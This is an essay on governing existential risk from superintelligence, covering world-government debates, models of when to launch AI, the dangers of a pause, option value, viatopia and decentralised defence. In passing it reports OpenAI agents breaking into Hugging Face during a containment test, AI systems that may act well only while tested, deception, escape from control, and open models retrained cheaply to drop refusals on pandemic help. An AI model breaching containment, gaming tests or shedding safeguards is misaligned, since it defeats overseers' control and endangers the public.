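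Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, raised a different objection when he interviewed Thiel in June 2025. He suggested that a ruler who wanted to control the world would welcome the surveillance and military technology that Thiel's companies had helped build. Thiel replied that he obviously didn't think he was doing that.

Strict limits on AI could also cost Thiel a great deal of money. He chairs Palantir, which sells AI software to armies, police forces and intelligence agencies, and his investment firm, Founders Fund, has backed OpenAI. This is a reason to check his claims carefully, but not to think them false. His financial interests also conflict, since Palantir profits from governments that want to watch people more closely.

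### Does very low risk require a central power?

Thiel fears a world state, while Bostrom gives reasons to want some of its powers. Yet both make it seem that humanity will eventually destroy itself without a world state. How true this is depends on how many people could cause such a disaster.

Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million might want to use a germ that one person could make at home and that would kill billions. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. If each tried once, the authorities could miss only about one attempt in 800,000 to have a 99% chance of stopping them all. If only five organisations could cause a disaster, and each tried once, inspectors would know where to look and could miss one attempt in 500 with the same 99% chance of stopping them all.

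Building the most advanced AI is much closer to the second case. It takes huge numbers of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and many skilled staff, so governments can find these projects without putting cameras in people's homes. An inspector at a data centre learns little about anyone's religion, friends or politics. The power to close such a project could still be abused, but it is much narrower than the power to watch everyone all the time.

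AI could become more like the homemade germ if training and running a dangerous system became cheap, or if someone stole or published a finished one. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a superintelligence might also discover an easy way to destroy humanity, and the knowledge could then spread. An agreement that covers only large projects would therefore have to stop dangerous systems from being built, because it could do little once they had spread.

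Countries have controlled some large dangers without a world government. Bostrom notes that the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, led countries to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. By his count, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no other group is believed ever to have had any. Both cases involved industrial activity that inspectors could look for, and companies could sell substitutes for the chemicals.

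But limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has not made them safe. Bostrom cites one estimate that nuclear war between the superpowers was more likely than not during the Cold War, though other scholars think the danger was always very low. Treaties among independent states have reduced some risks, but nobody has shown that they can keep a risk low enough, for long enough, to provide existential security.

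Nobody has shown that a central power could do so either. It would face its own risks of capture, error and civil war, which count towards the total. Suppose that independent states, cooperating as well as they can, would leave a 3% chance of existential catastrophe this century. A world authority that cut this to 1% but had a 4% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny would raise the total to about 5%. The authority would lower the total only if its chance of becoming a tyranny were below about 2%.

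Even Hanson, who opposes anything like world government, accepts that preventing a few exceptional dangers would take much weaker coordination than freezing social change. Bostrom's argument also requires only a limited power, which would stop acts nearly everyone condemns and settle only the gravest disputes between states. This power need not be a single ruler, since he allows for strong institutions that many countries run together. Some protection could also come from [defences that no central authority controls].

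The case for a central power is therefore strongest if anyone could make a weapon that no one could defend against. Nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible. For superintelligence, the more urgent problem is to get a small number of companies and governments to accept limits, with each able to check that the others comply, while their projects are still too large to hide.

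## How long is it worth waiting for safer AI?

Limits on large AI projects would give people more time to make superintelligence safe, but waiting is also dangerous. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, old age and other causes, or about 62 million a year. A superintelligence might have saved some of them. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also destroy civilisation before anyone finishes the safety work. The best time to launch depends on how quickly waiting makes the launch safer and how much danger people face in the meantime.

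### When to stop waiting

Binder (2021) proposed a very simple model of this choice, which Bostrom summarises. Humanity faces a background hazard, meaning a chance each year that something other than superintelligence destroys it. It can launch a superintelligence at any time, and the launch is more likely to succeed the longer people have worked on safety. So

chance of a good outcome = chance of surviving the wait × chance that the launch succeeds.

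Each year of waiting lowers the chance of surviving the background hazard until launch, but raises the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of success rises by a larger percentage each year than the chance of survival falls. The best time to launch is when the two percentages are equal.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Binder's. Suppose a launch today would have a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and safety work halves this risk every five years. The chance of success grows by about 3.5% a year at first, 1.5% after five years, 0.7% after ten and 0.2% after nineteen. If the background hazard is 0.2% a year, humanity should therefore wait about 19 years. If it is 2.5% a year, the best wait is only about two years.

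| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Chance of a good outcome, 0.2% yearly hazard | Chance of a good outcome, 2.5% yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 15% | 84.5% | 80.7% |
| 5 | 10% | 89.1% | 79.4% |
| 10 | 5% | 93.1% | 74.0% |
| 19 | 1.4% | 94.9% | 61.3% |
| 40 | 0.1% | 92.2% | 36.8% |

A hazard of 0.2% a year is close to the rate implied by Ord's estimate of a one-in-six existential risk this century. His figure includes AI, so the hazard from everything else should be lower. At 0.05% a year, the best wait would be 29 years. A hazard of 2.5% a year would be far too high for human extinction, but it is roughly the yearly chance of dying for someone who can expect to live another 40 years. The last column therefore applies to someone who cares only about living to see a successful launch.

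People who agree about every fact can therefore disagree about when to launch. Someone thinking about humanity's survival would wait until the risk had fallen to 1.4%, while someone thinking about their own survival would accept 15%. In this example, anyone whose yearly chance of dying is above about 3.5% would do best to launch immediately. This is a reason to worry about leaving the decision to an elderly ruler or to a government that expects to lose a war.

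For humanity, waiting too long also does fairly little harm. Waiting 40 years instead of 19 lowers the chance of a good outcome by less than three percentage points, whereas launching immediately lowers it by 15. For an individual, waiting too long is the more harmful mistake, and launching immediately loses almost nothing.

The model's conclusion changes completely if the background hazard can fall. If the hazard stays constant forever, it will eventually kill everyone, so even a launch with a 99% risk is better than never launching. But suppose the 0.2% hazard also halves every five years, because people get better at preventing wars and pandemics. Waiting another year then always improves humanity's chance of survival, which approaches 98.6% without any launch. Superintelligence might still be worth building for its other benefits, but humanity would no longer need it to avoid extinction.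 How long to wait therefore depends on whether humanity can reach existential security by other means, as Ord hopes.

### The patient who needs surgery

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom asks, from a person-affecting view, what would be best for people who already exist. He leaves out the future lives he counted in "Astronomical Waste", along with unusual considerations such as whether we live in a simulation and whether digital minds matter morally.

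Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, but refusing it means facing a smaller danger every day. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a healthy person can decline to play, while everyone alive today is going to die if nothing changes.

His first calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country for the rest of their life, which works out at about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. When the risk of failure is *x*, launching raises life expectancy if

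(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

Bostrom told a reader who objected to the 97% risk figure that it shows only when launching would increase average life expectancy. He does not say that a 97% risk would be acceptable. The figure ignores who gets the extra years, and whether people value a year in the distant future as much as next year. It also leaves out the option of waiting. A patient may be better off having an operation today than never having it, and still do best to wait for a better surgeon.

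### How long existing people should wait

Bostrom's second model adds this option. If *p(t)* is the risk of a launch after *t* years, a person's expected remaining years are

40 × (1 − e^(−*t*/40)) + e^(−*t*/40) × (1 − *p(t)*) × 1,400.

The first part is the number of years people live while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance of a successful launch, times the 1,400 years that follow. In the example where a 20% risk halves every five years, this formula gives a best wait of 2.2 years, almost the same as the wait Binder's rule gives with a 2.5% hazard.

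The table shows some of Bostrom's results. In the last three columns, people discount the future by 3% a year, so a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as a year today.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | 20%, with discounting | 50%, with discounting | 80%, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never | Never |
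| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 142 years | 612 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | Launch now | 29 years | 76 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

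Bostrom finds that a long wait makes sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at an intermediate rate. If safety improves very fast, a short wait brings most of the benefit. Without discounting, a long wait isn't worthwhile when safety improves very slowly either, because most people would die before launching AI became much safer.

But this pattern depends on how much people value living for many centuries. With a 3% discount rate, the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth only about 33 undiscounted years, while the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching then falls from 97% to 44%. Very few people know how much they would value being alive at 900, so a recommendation that can switch from "launch now" to "never" depending on that value is hard to trust.

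If life after the launch would also be better, people have more reason to hurry. Making it twice as good raises the 44% threshold to 72%. Bostrom notes that when the improvement is large enough, discounting favours an earlier launch instead of a later one, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

He then allows for caution, since most people wouldn't bet their life on a coin toss to double the time they have left. He uses a typical estimate of this caution from health economics, 3% discounting, and a life twice as good. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8.4 years, and the launch would still have about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

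Launching AI while it is still dangerous can be best for existing people because so many of them would die during a longer wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, the best time for existing people to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is 32% and their average remaining life is 774 years. Waiting 50 years would reduce the risk to 4%, but 71% of existing people would be dead by then, and the average would fall to 414 years. For anyone who cares about humanity as a whole, however, waiting 50 years is far better.

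A small concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. One reader of the paper asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone born later. In this example, they could wait about 22 years instead of nine, which would halve the risk to 16%.

Existing people don't all have the same interests either. If a 50% risk falls by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left should want a launch after about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom thinks that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to hurry, and that a society which gives extra weight to the worst-off should launch sooner. He rejects the contrary view that a life is more or less complete at seventy, which would favour waiting for the sake of the young.

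Bostrom's evidence includes a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This supports Bostrom's claim that old people value staying alive, but it also suggests they are reluctant to trade time for a better life, so they might not want to gamble the years they have on an early launch.

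### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will still apply. Once developers have the real system, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects safety research to progress rapidly at that point, then slow down as researchers solve the easier problems.

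In one of his scenarios, AGI is already available, and the launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is just long enough to cover the two periods of fastest decline and would cut the risk to about 26%.

If the planner can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, in the model it is often best to hurry. Bostrom's phrase for reaching AGI quickly and then pausing is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is five years away and the risk would fall by only 5% a year until then. With an initial risk of 20% or 50%, existing people would do best to skip those five years, if they could, and then pause for 1.3 years with the finished system.

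The advice depends on the burst of progress, and the rates in the scenario are assumed rather than measured. The advice also assumes that a finished system is harmless until its developers launch it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, the stage when Bostrom wants developers to slow down. A much more capable system might do its worst damage before anyone decides to release it.

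He also considers what to do when nobody knows the initial risk. In this version, developers test the system repeatedly, and each test fails with a probability equal to the current risk. Suppose a system has either a 5% or an 80% chance of causing catastrophe, with both equally likely. If it passes three tests, ignoring any improvement between them, the chance that its risk is 5% rises from 50% to 99%. If the possible risks are 10% and 20%, three passes raise the chance that it has the lower risk to only 59%. Tests like these can't show that a system is safe enough, though they can identify a terrible one.

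The best plan is then to launch sooner if the system keeps passing its tests and wait longer if it fails, instead of fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the risk rises slightly. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. The model leaves out the possibility that a system recognises a test and behaves well until it is over.

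Better medicine could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, even without AGI, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to postpone AGI's launch for 50 years, since most of them would live to see it. But AI systems just short of AGI might make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people create biological weapons, and then a shorter pause would be better.

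### How a pause could do harm

Calculating the best launch date assumes that someone can choose it. In practice, companies and governments compete, and Bostrom lists many ways an attempt to pause could leave the world worse off.

A pause might not hold, because work could move to secret projects or to countries that refused to join. An exemption for national security could shift research from companies to the military, where there might be less public oversight and more danger of a coup. If computers and algorithms kept improving while developers held off building new systems, AI abilities could jump suddenly when the pause ended. People would also have missed the chance to learn from living with weaker systems.

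Even a pause that holds could be dangerous. Bostrom warns that enforcing it could push the world towards totalitarianism, and that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. The ban could become permanent without anyone intending it. If each group of leaders were healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, each might leave the launch to the next.

The timing of a pause also matters, because if it came years before it was useful, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when they needed to.

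Bostrom considers some kinds of pause less dangerous than others. A developer with a clear lead could stop for a while to improve safety, and the pause would end naturally when a rival caught up. This needs no new authority, but in early 2026 it was unclear who was ahead, and Bostrom put any lead at a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but would bring more of the dangers above. A worldwide ban could prevent work from moving elsewhere, but if it lasted too long, development could not continue anywhere. In a more limited version, the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

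Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these harms are, so his list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research even if the campaign for a pause fails. In the earlier example with a 0.2% background hazard, a five-year pause raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 89%. The side effects would cancel this gain if they added about a 10% chance of permanent catastrophe. A 10% chance seems high for a short pause by one company, but perhaps not for an enforcement system that could last for generations.

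### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who says that Bostrom greatly influenced his views on AI, found the paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it counts only people who exist today, although Bostrom made his name partly by arguing for the importance of future generations. Bostrom states this limitation openly, but Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom make a case for haste and then, if challenged, say that he was only exploring one moral view.

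Häggström also argues that the calculation replaces people's preferences with an estimate of their wellbeing. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. Many also want humanity to continue after they die. He does not rule out all paternalism, but he rejects the kind that would give people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

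His last objection is about consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a total ban, which even he thinks might be too much. But he thinks it reasonable to require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population for such a momentous step, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent at all.

Bostrom replied to similar complaints from readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it is worth studying separately because it may form part of a more plausible moral view. He agreed that people care about their children, which favours a later launch, but pointed out that they also care about their parents, which favours an earlier one. He accepted that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis. He had originally planned to include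 one based on existential risk, but left it for future work that he said might never happen.

Bostrom returned to the comparison with surgery when discussing who should decide. The patient makes the final decision, he argued, but it is still useful for someone to work out the risks and benefits beforehand. This is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't remove the difficulty that billions of patients would have to share one operation, including many who would refuse it. Bostrom also conceded that it was plausible people would quote the paper as a general argument for speed.

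One commenter argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out. Under Bostrom's models, tiny chances aren't worth betting on, since even the simplest model requires about a 3% chance of success. But if people in 1800 had faced a gamble with a 5% chance of very long life and a 95% chance of extinction, it would have been worth taking under the simplest model, even though almost certainly nobody would be alive today if they had taken it.

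Another reader noticed that the model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as certainly killing 97% of people. It would therefore favour killing almost everybody to give a few survivors extremely long lives, which most people would find monstrous. Bostrom replied that the two cases may differ morally, because killing people by lottery is not the same as allowing a technology to develop, and a lottery leaves the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives. However, anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason to think the gamble with everyone's life is worse, because it probably leaves nobody to rebuild.

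Critics also say that the surgery comparison leaves out other treatments. Medical research, perhaps helped by narrower AI, might slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom shows how this would lengthen the best wait, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is, so in his main tables he in effect assumes it won't happen. The tables also leave out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the superintelligence. Both omissions make an early launch look better than it should.

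### Could slower growth be more dangerous?

Economists have studied the related question of whether rapid technological progress makes humanity more or less likely to survive overall. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, which he later developed with Philip Trammell, humanity leaves its time of perils by becoming rich enough to spend heavily on safety. According to Bostrom's summary of the 2020 model, faster growth can shorten this period and so improve the chance of long-term survival, even if it makes the near future more dangerous.

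Suppose the world faces a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year until it is four times as rich as it is now. If the economy grows by 1% a year, this dangerous stage lasts 139 years and the total chance of catastrophe is 24%. If it grows by 2%, the stage lasts 70 years and the total is 13%. Faster growth would still be safer even if it raised the yearly risk to 0.3%, since the total would then be 19%. If growth stopped, humanity would remain in danger until something destroyed it. Stagnation could therefore raise the total risk even if the yearly risk stayed the same.

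This argument works only if the danger builds up over time and people use their wealth to reduce it, which Thorstad doubts. It also doesn't apply easily to a transition risk such as the launch of superintelligence. Getting rich faster brings the launch forward but doesn't make it safer unless people spend the new wealth on preparing for it.

In the economist Charles Jones's 2024 model, a planner decides how long to use an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom reports that the answer depends heavily on how quickly people stop benefiting from extra wealth.

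An invented example shows why. Suppose AI makes income grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. After 40 years, there would be a 33% chance that everyone had died, but if people survived, they would be about 45 times as rich. If every doubling of income adds a fifth of today's wellbeing, survivors would have 2.1 times today's wellbeing. The expected value would be 0.67 × 2.1, or about 1.4 times today's wellbeing, so the gamble looks worthwhile. But if each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, survivors would have about 1.4 times today's wellbeing, and the expected value would be only about 0.93 times today's. In that case, never starting would be better than continuing for 40 years, and stopping after about ten years would be better still.

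People who already have enough money might still accept a large risk to live longer, because an extra decade of good health could add much more to their lives than an extra holiday. Jones finds that the total risk worth accepting rises greatly if the AI also reduces death rates. For the same reason, Bostrom's results depend heavily on his assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing, and a cure from another source would weaken the case for hurrying.

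### Would never building it be a catastrophe?

Some people who care mainly about the long-term future argue that never building advanced AI would be an existential catastrophe, because a permanent loss of potential counts as one. Without such AI, they say, people may never cure ageing, settle other star systems or protect themselves against every natural disaster. A civilisation that gave up AI might remain comfortable for a very long time and still achieve almost none of what it could have.

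The argument needs two premises that are far from certain. One is that there is no substitute for AI. People might make the same discoveries more slowly, or improve their own intelligence. Natural disasters alone give them little reason to hurry, since on Ord's estimate of natural risk, humanity would survive such disasters for about a million years on average.

The other premise is that the decision would be permanent. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a ban with no end date, seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, according to Bostrom. A ban with a 1% chance of ending each year would have a 63% chance of ending within a century. On Ord's figures, even a delay of thousands of years would reduce humanity's potential very little.

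Waiting still carries the risk that a pause becomes a permanent ban. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of extinction from launching superintelligence from 20% to 5%, and that never building it would be as bad as extinction. Leaving aside other dangers, the pause would be worthwhile if it had less than about a 16% chance of becoming permanent. If a world without superintelligence were worth half as much as a successful launch, that limit would rise to about 33%.

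## Can a society be made safe and still be able to change course?

A pause before launching superintelligence is useful partly because people may learn something during it. Economists have studied the same benefit in decisions about land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a reversible choice has extra value, called option value, when the alternative is irreversible and better information is on its way.

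Suppose a government could flood a valley to build a dam, which would bring $10 million of benefits in each of the next two decades. The untouched valley is worth $7 million in the first decade. In the second it will turn out to be worth either $20 million, because a plant there yields a new medicine, or nothing, and the two are equally likely. Building now is worth $20 million. Protecting the valley for both decades is worth 7 + 10 = $17 million on average, so building looks better. But the government could also wait ten years and build only if the valley turns out to be worthless:

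7 + (0.5 × 20) + (0.5 × 10) = 22.

Waiting is therefore the best choice, and the extra $5 million is the option value. It exists only because the government will learn about the plant and can act on what it learns. If nobody found out about the plant in time, leaving the valley alone for the first decade would be worth $17 million whatever the government did next. If the government could remove the dam at no cost, the best choice would be to build now and take the dam down if the valley proved valuable, which would be worth $25 million.

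Extinction and lock-in are both irreversible, like flooding the valley. After extinction nobody is left to learn anything, and after lock-in people may discover a mistake without being able to correct it. Option value is therefore a reason to avoid both, even if the values to be locked in are the ones that seem best today.

### When waiting also closes options

The valley was in no danger while the government waited, but humanity may be in danger while it waits. Suppose a society can permanently adopt one of two constitutions, A or B, and thinks there is a 60% chance that A is the right one. The right constitution is worth 100, the wrong one 20 and extinction 0. Adopting A now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. If the society waits a century, it loses 10 but finds out which constitution is right and adopts it, so waiting is worth 100 − 10 = 90.

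Now suppose adopting either constitution would end the danger of extinction, but the society might die out while it waits. Waiting is better only if the chance of extinction during that century is below about 24%.

The society might also fail to use what it learns. If it would switch to B only half the time when B is right, waiting is worth 74, and the highest acceptable risk of extinction falls to 8%. If it would switch less than about 31% of the time when B is right, it shouldn't wait even if waiting is perfectly safe. People who want to postpone a permanent choice therefore need a reason to think later generations will be better at making it.

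A country that refuses to commit itself may also lose its options if a rival imposes its own values on everyone before it decides. Its leaders might therefore argue that they have to take control first to keep the future open, but leaders who wanted to keep power forever would make the same argument.

### Viatopia

MacAskill applies similar reasoning to society as a whole. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) develops his idea of viatopia, a stage from which people could reach a near-best future without having decided beforehand what it should be. He compares it to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but knows a good education will help, and to lost travellers who climb to higher ground to see where they are. He and Ord used to promote the long reflection, which he now treats as only one form viatopia could take.

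MacAskill contrasts this aim with utopianism, the attempt to work out an ideal society and build it. People in every generation have been confident they knew what a perfect society looked like, and their descendants have found many of these designs appalling. He expects later generations to judge our own designs no more favorably.

MacAskill also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which Popper called piecemeal engineering and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. He sees a lot in favour of this approach, but he thinks superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and people will need a way to decide between them. They might have to choose, for example, between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to become wiser and better at cooperating. Someone who looks only at the most pressing problem might choose the cures and put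 the long-term future at risk.

MacAskill borrows an idea from the philosopher John Rawls to guide such choices without a final destination in mind. Rawls held that rational people want certain things, such as health and freedom of thought, whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that societies have similar needs, including wealth, scientific and technical knowledge, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, gains from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that would help a society choose well, such as keeping a wide variety of futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging debates so that better arguments win over time. The list is provisional, and he leaves the concrete institutions for later essays.

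Safety is one of several features of a viatopia. A society that made catastrophe almost impossible by ending free debate would not be a viatopia, because it would have lost its means of working out where it should go.

The last condition on the list is harder to fit with the others. MacAskill wants enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. If a majority one day wanted to abolish free debate, a viatopia would have to either stop them, which would close one option, or let them, which might close many more. A constitution can soften this conflict by making some rules slow to change. Suppose that abolishing free debate required a two-thirds majority in three votes, held ten years apart. A frightened public could not do it in a single year, but a public that still wanted it after twenty years could. But somebody would have to enforce the rule for those twenty years,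 even against a government that wanted to break it. An enforcer strong enough to do that might be strong enough to stop any change at all.

Some readers of the essay have asked whether aiming for viatopia would ever lead to different choices from piecemeal reform, since reformers also want wealth, peace and safety. The choices would probably be the same on most matters, but they would differ when a measure solves a problem today by giving something up permanently. For example, two powers close to war might settle their dispute by dividing all the other star systems between them forever. A piecemeal reformer would have good reason to sign the treaty, but someone aiming for viatopia would want it to expire.

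Others think markets could do the same job. If governments prevented monopolies and taxed companies for harm to third parties, the future could emerge from people's choices without anyone planning it. But in economic theory, markets under ideal conditions are only guaranteed to reach a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A world where one person owns everything and everyone else lives in misery can meet that condition. To get a good result, governments would have to redistribute wealth, and they would need some idea of what they were aiming for.

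Some items on MacAskill's list are also probably not useful for every aim. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, notes that some people see a retreat from technology as progress because it would make room for other values. A society that pursued ever greater technical power to keep its options open would already have rejected the option these people prefer.

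### Solving problems as they arise

Piecemeal reform has a good record with new technology. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen writes that for every lasting failure, such as asbestos or leaded petrol, existing institutions have largely overcome the early problems of thousands of other inventions. In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann thought there was no cure-all for the dangers of technology and that the best available response was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

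Reform of this kind works when people notice a problem while it is still small and can adapt faster than it grows. It also helps if someone has already started working on a solution. DuPont, the world's largest maker of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade before it publicly supported replacing those chemicals.

Nielsen doubts that superintelligence would allow so much time. His example is Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry but told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. A government that acted only on visible problems would have had nothing to act on until the first explosion. Nielsen expects the piecemeal approach to keep working well in the short term, which could make people more confident in it just before it fails.

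### Spreading AI out to limit the damage

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society will have time to adapt. In "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. Electric power made little difference to productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades for the same reason, however quickly the technology improves. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now two years old, but their argument rests mainly on how slowly organisations change.

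They also think people will catch dangerous systems early. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to be certain that their view of AI is right, and they prefer policies that would do some good, or at least no harm, even if it is wrong. They reject attempts to put a probability on AI catastrophe, because there is no record of similar events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Their main recommendation is resilience, which they, like Wildavsky, define as the ability to cope with harm that nobody predicted.

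| Aim | Examples | Effect if AI does become a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the foundations of democracy | A free press, fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Build knowledge and skill | Research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Still useful |
| Prepare for particular harms | Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, better computer security | Still useful |
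| Spread out AI and its oversight | Open model releases, AI tools for defenders, several competing regulators | Might make it harder to control |

They oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify). The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so they expect governments could enforce such limits only with increasingly harsh measures.

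They also think the limits would make society more fragile. If thousands of products relied on the same few models, one flaw would expose all of them, just as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. If someone stole or leaked a restricted model, a society that had counted on keeping it secret would have few other defences. Fewer researchers would have the access needed to find faults. Developers might even give AI more power in the name of safety, for example by letting a chatbot read people's search history to judge whether a request was malicious.

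This approach suits dangers that do limited damage each time and leave people able to respond. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, but email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop many frauds. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli during a containment test, which also supports the claim that AI can help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do.

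The approach is less convincing for the most capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's risks to come mainly from its use in the world, not from its development, but the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The slow spread of AI through offices and hospitals would not have prevented the break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor also regard deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can keep working on, which is reasonable as long as each failure leaves the developers alive and in control.

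Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open releases could help a superintelligence escape control. They advise governments to pursue the policies in the fourth group cautiously for now, and to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But nobody can recall a model once people around the world have copies of it, while a government can abolish a licence later. As with the valley, this is a reason to delay releasing the most capable models. Nonproliferation isn't fully reversible either, since a company or government with sole control of powerful AI could use it to keep the restrictions in place. Which policy leaves more options open depends on whether loss of control or concentration of power is the greater danger.

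### Building defences faster than weapons

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed another decentralized approach to safety in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". Under "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, people would speed up technologies that protect against attack, especially those that individuals and communities can use without relying on a central authority. Nielsen supports this idea and has a related one, "coceleration", which means speeding up safety, broadly understood, along with technical progress.

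Nielsen's model is fire protection. People build with safer materials, install alarms and pay for fire brigades rather than trying to invent a match that can't burn down a house. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on such protection and still lost $55 billion to fires. Nielsen thinks defence against engineered viruses might need a similar effort, with buildings that stop germs from spreading and perhaps wearable devices that detect them.

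Defences like these have a great advantage over bans and surveillance, since they give nobody the power to stop other people from doing things. They also work whether the attacker is a terrorist, a government or a machine. A building that can stop an engineered virus from spreading will also stop a lot of flu, so it is useful even if the feared attack never comes.

How much protection they give depends on what happens when one attack gets through. Suppose there are three layers of defence, each of which independently stops 90% of attacks. Only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If people attempt 1,000 attacks and each would kill 1,000 people, the defences reduce the expected deaths from a million to a thousand. But if a single success would kill everyone, humanity has a 63% chance of dying out, because

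1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

Defences that would be very successful against ordinary terrorism would therefore be far too weak against an extinction weapon. They would also have to be ready in time. Fire protection developed over thousands of years, but a superintelligence might discover new weapons faster than people could rebuild their cities.

Nielsen suspects that no defence would work against some "recipes for ruin", his term for cheap, simple methods by which a small group could do catastrophic damage. His examples include tiny machines that copy themselves and spread. Where no defence would work, he thinks the only safe course may be not to develop the technology that leads to these methods.

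Work on defence can also help attackers. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax expert at an army biodefence laboratory, who had helped with the investigation.

### Is it a mistake to work on making AI obedient?

Nielsen concludes, controversially, that making AI do what its developers and users want is necessary, but that people have confused it with making the world safe. A perfectly obedient AI could still help a cult design a virus. Developers can train it to refuse, but other people can undo the training. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model so that it gave far more help to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Better-behaved AI is also easier to sell, so Nielsen fears that making AI obedient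 brings dangerous abilities sooner. He would rather people strengthened institutions and defences outside the AI companies.

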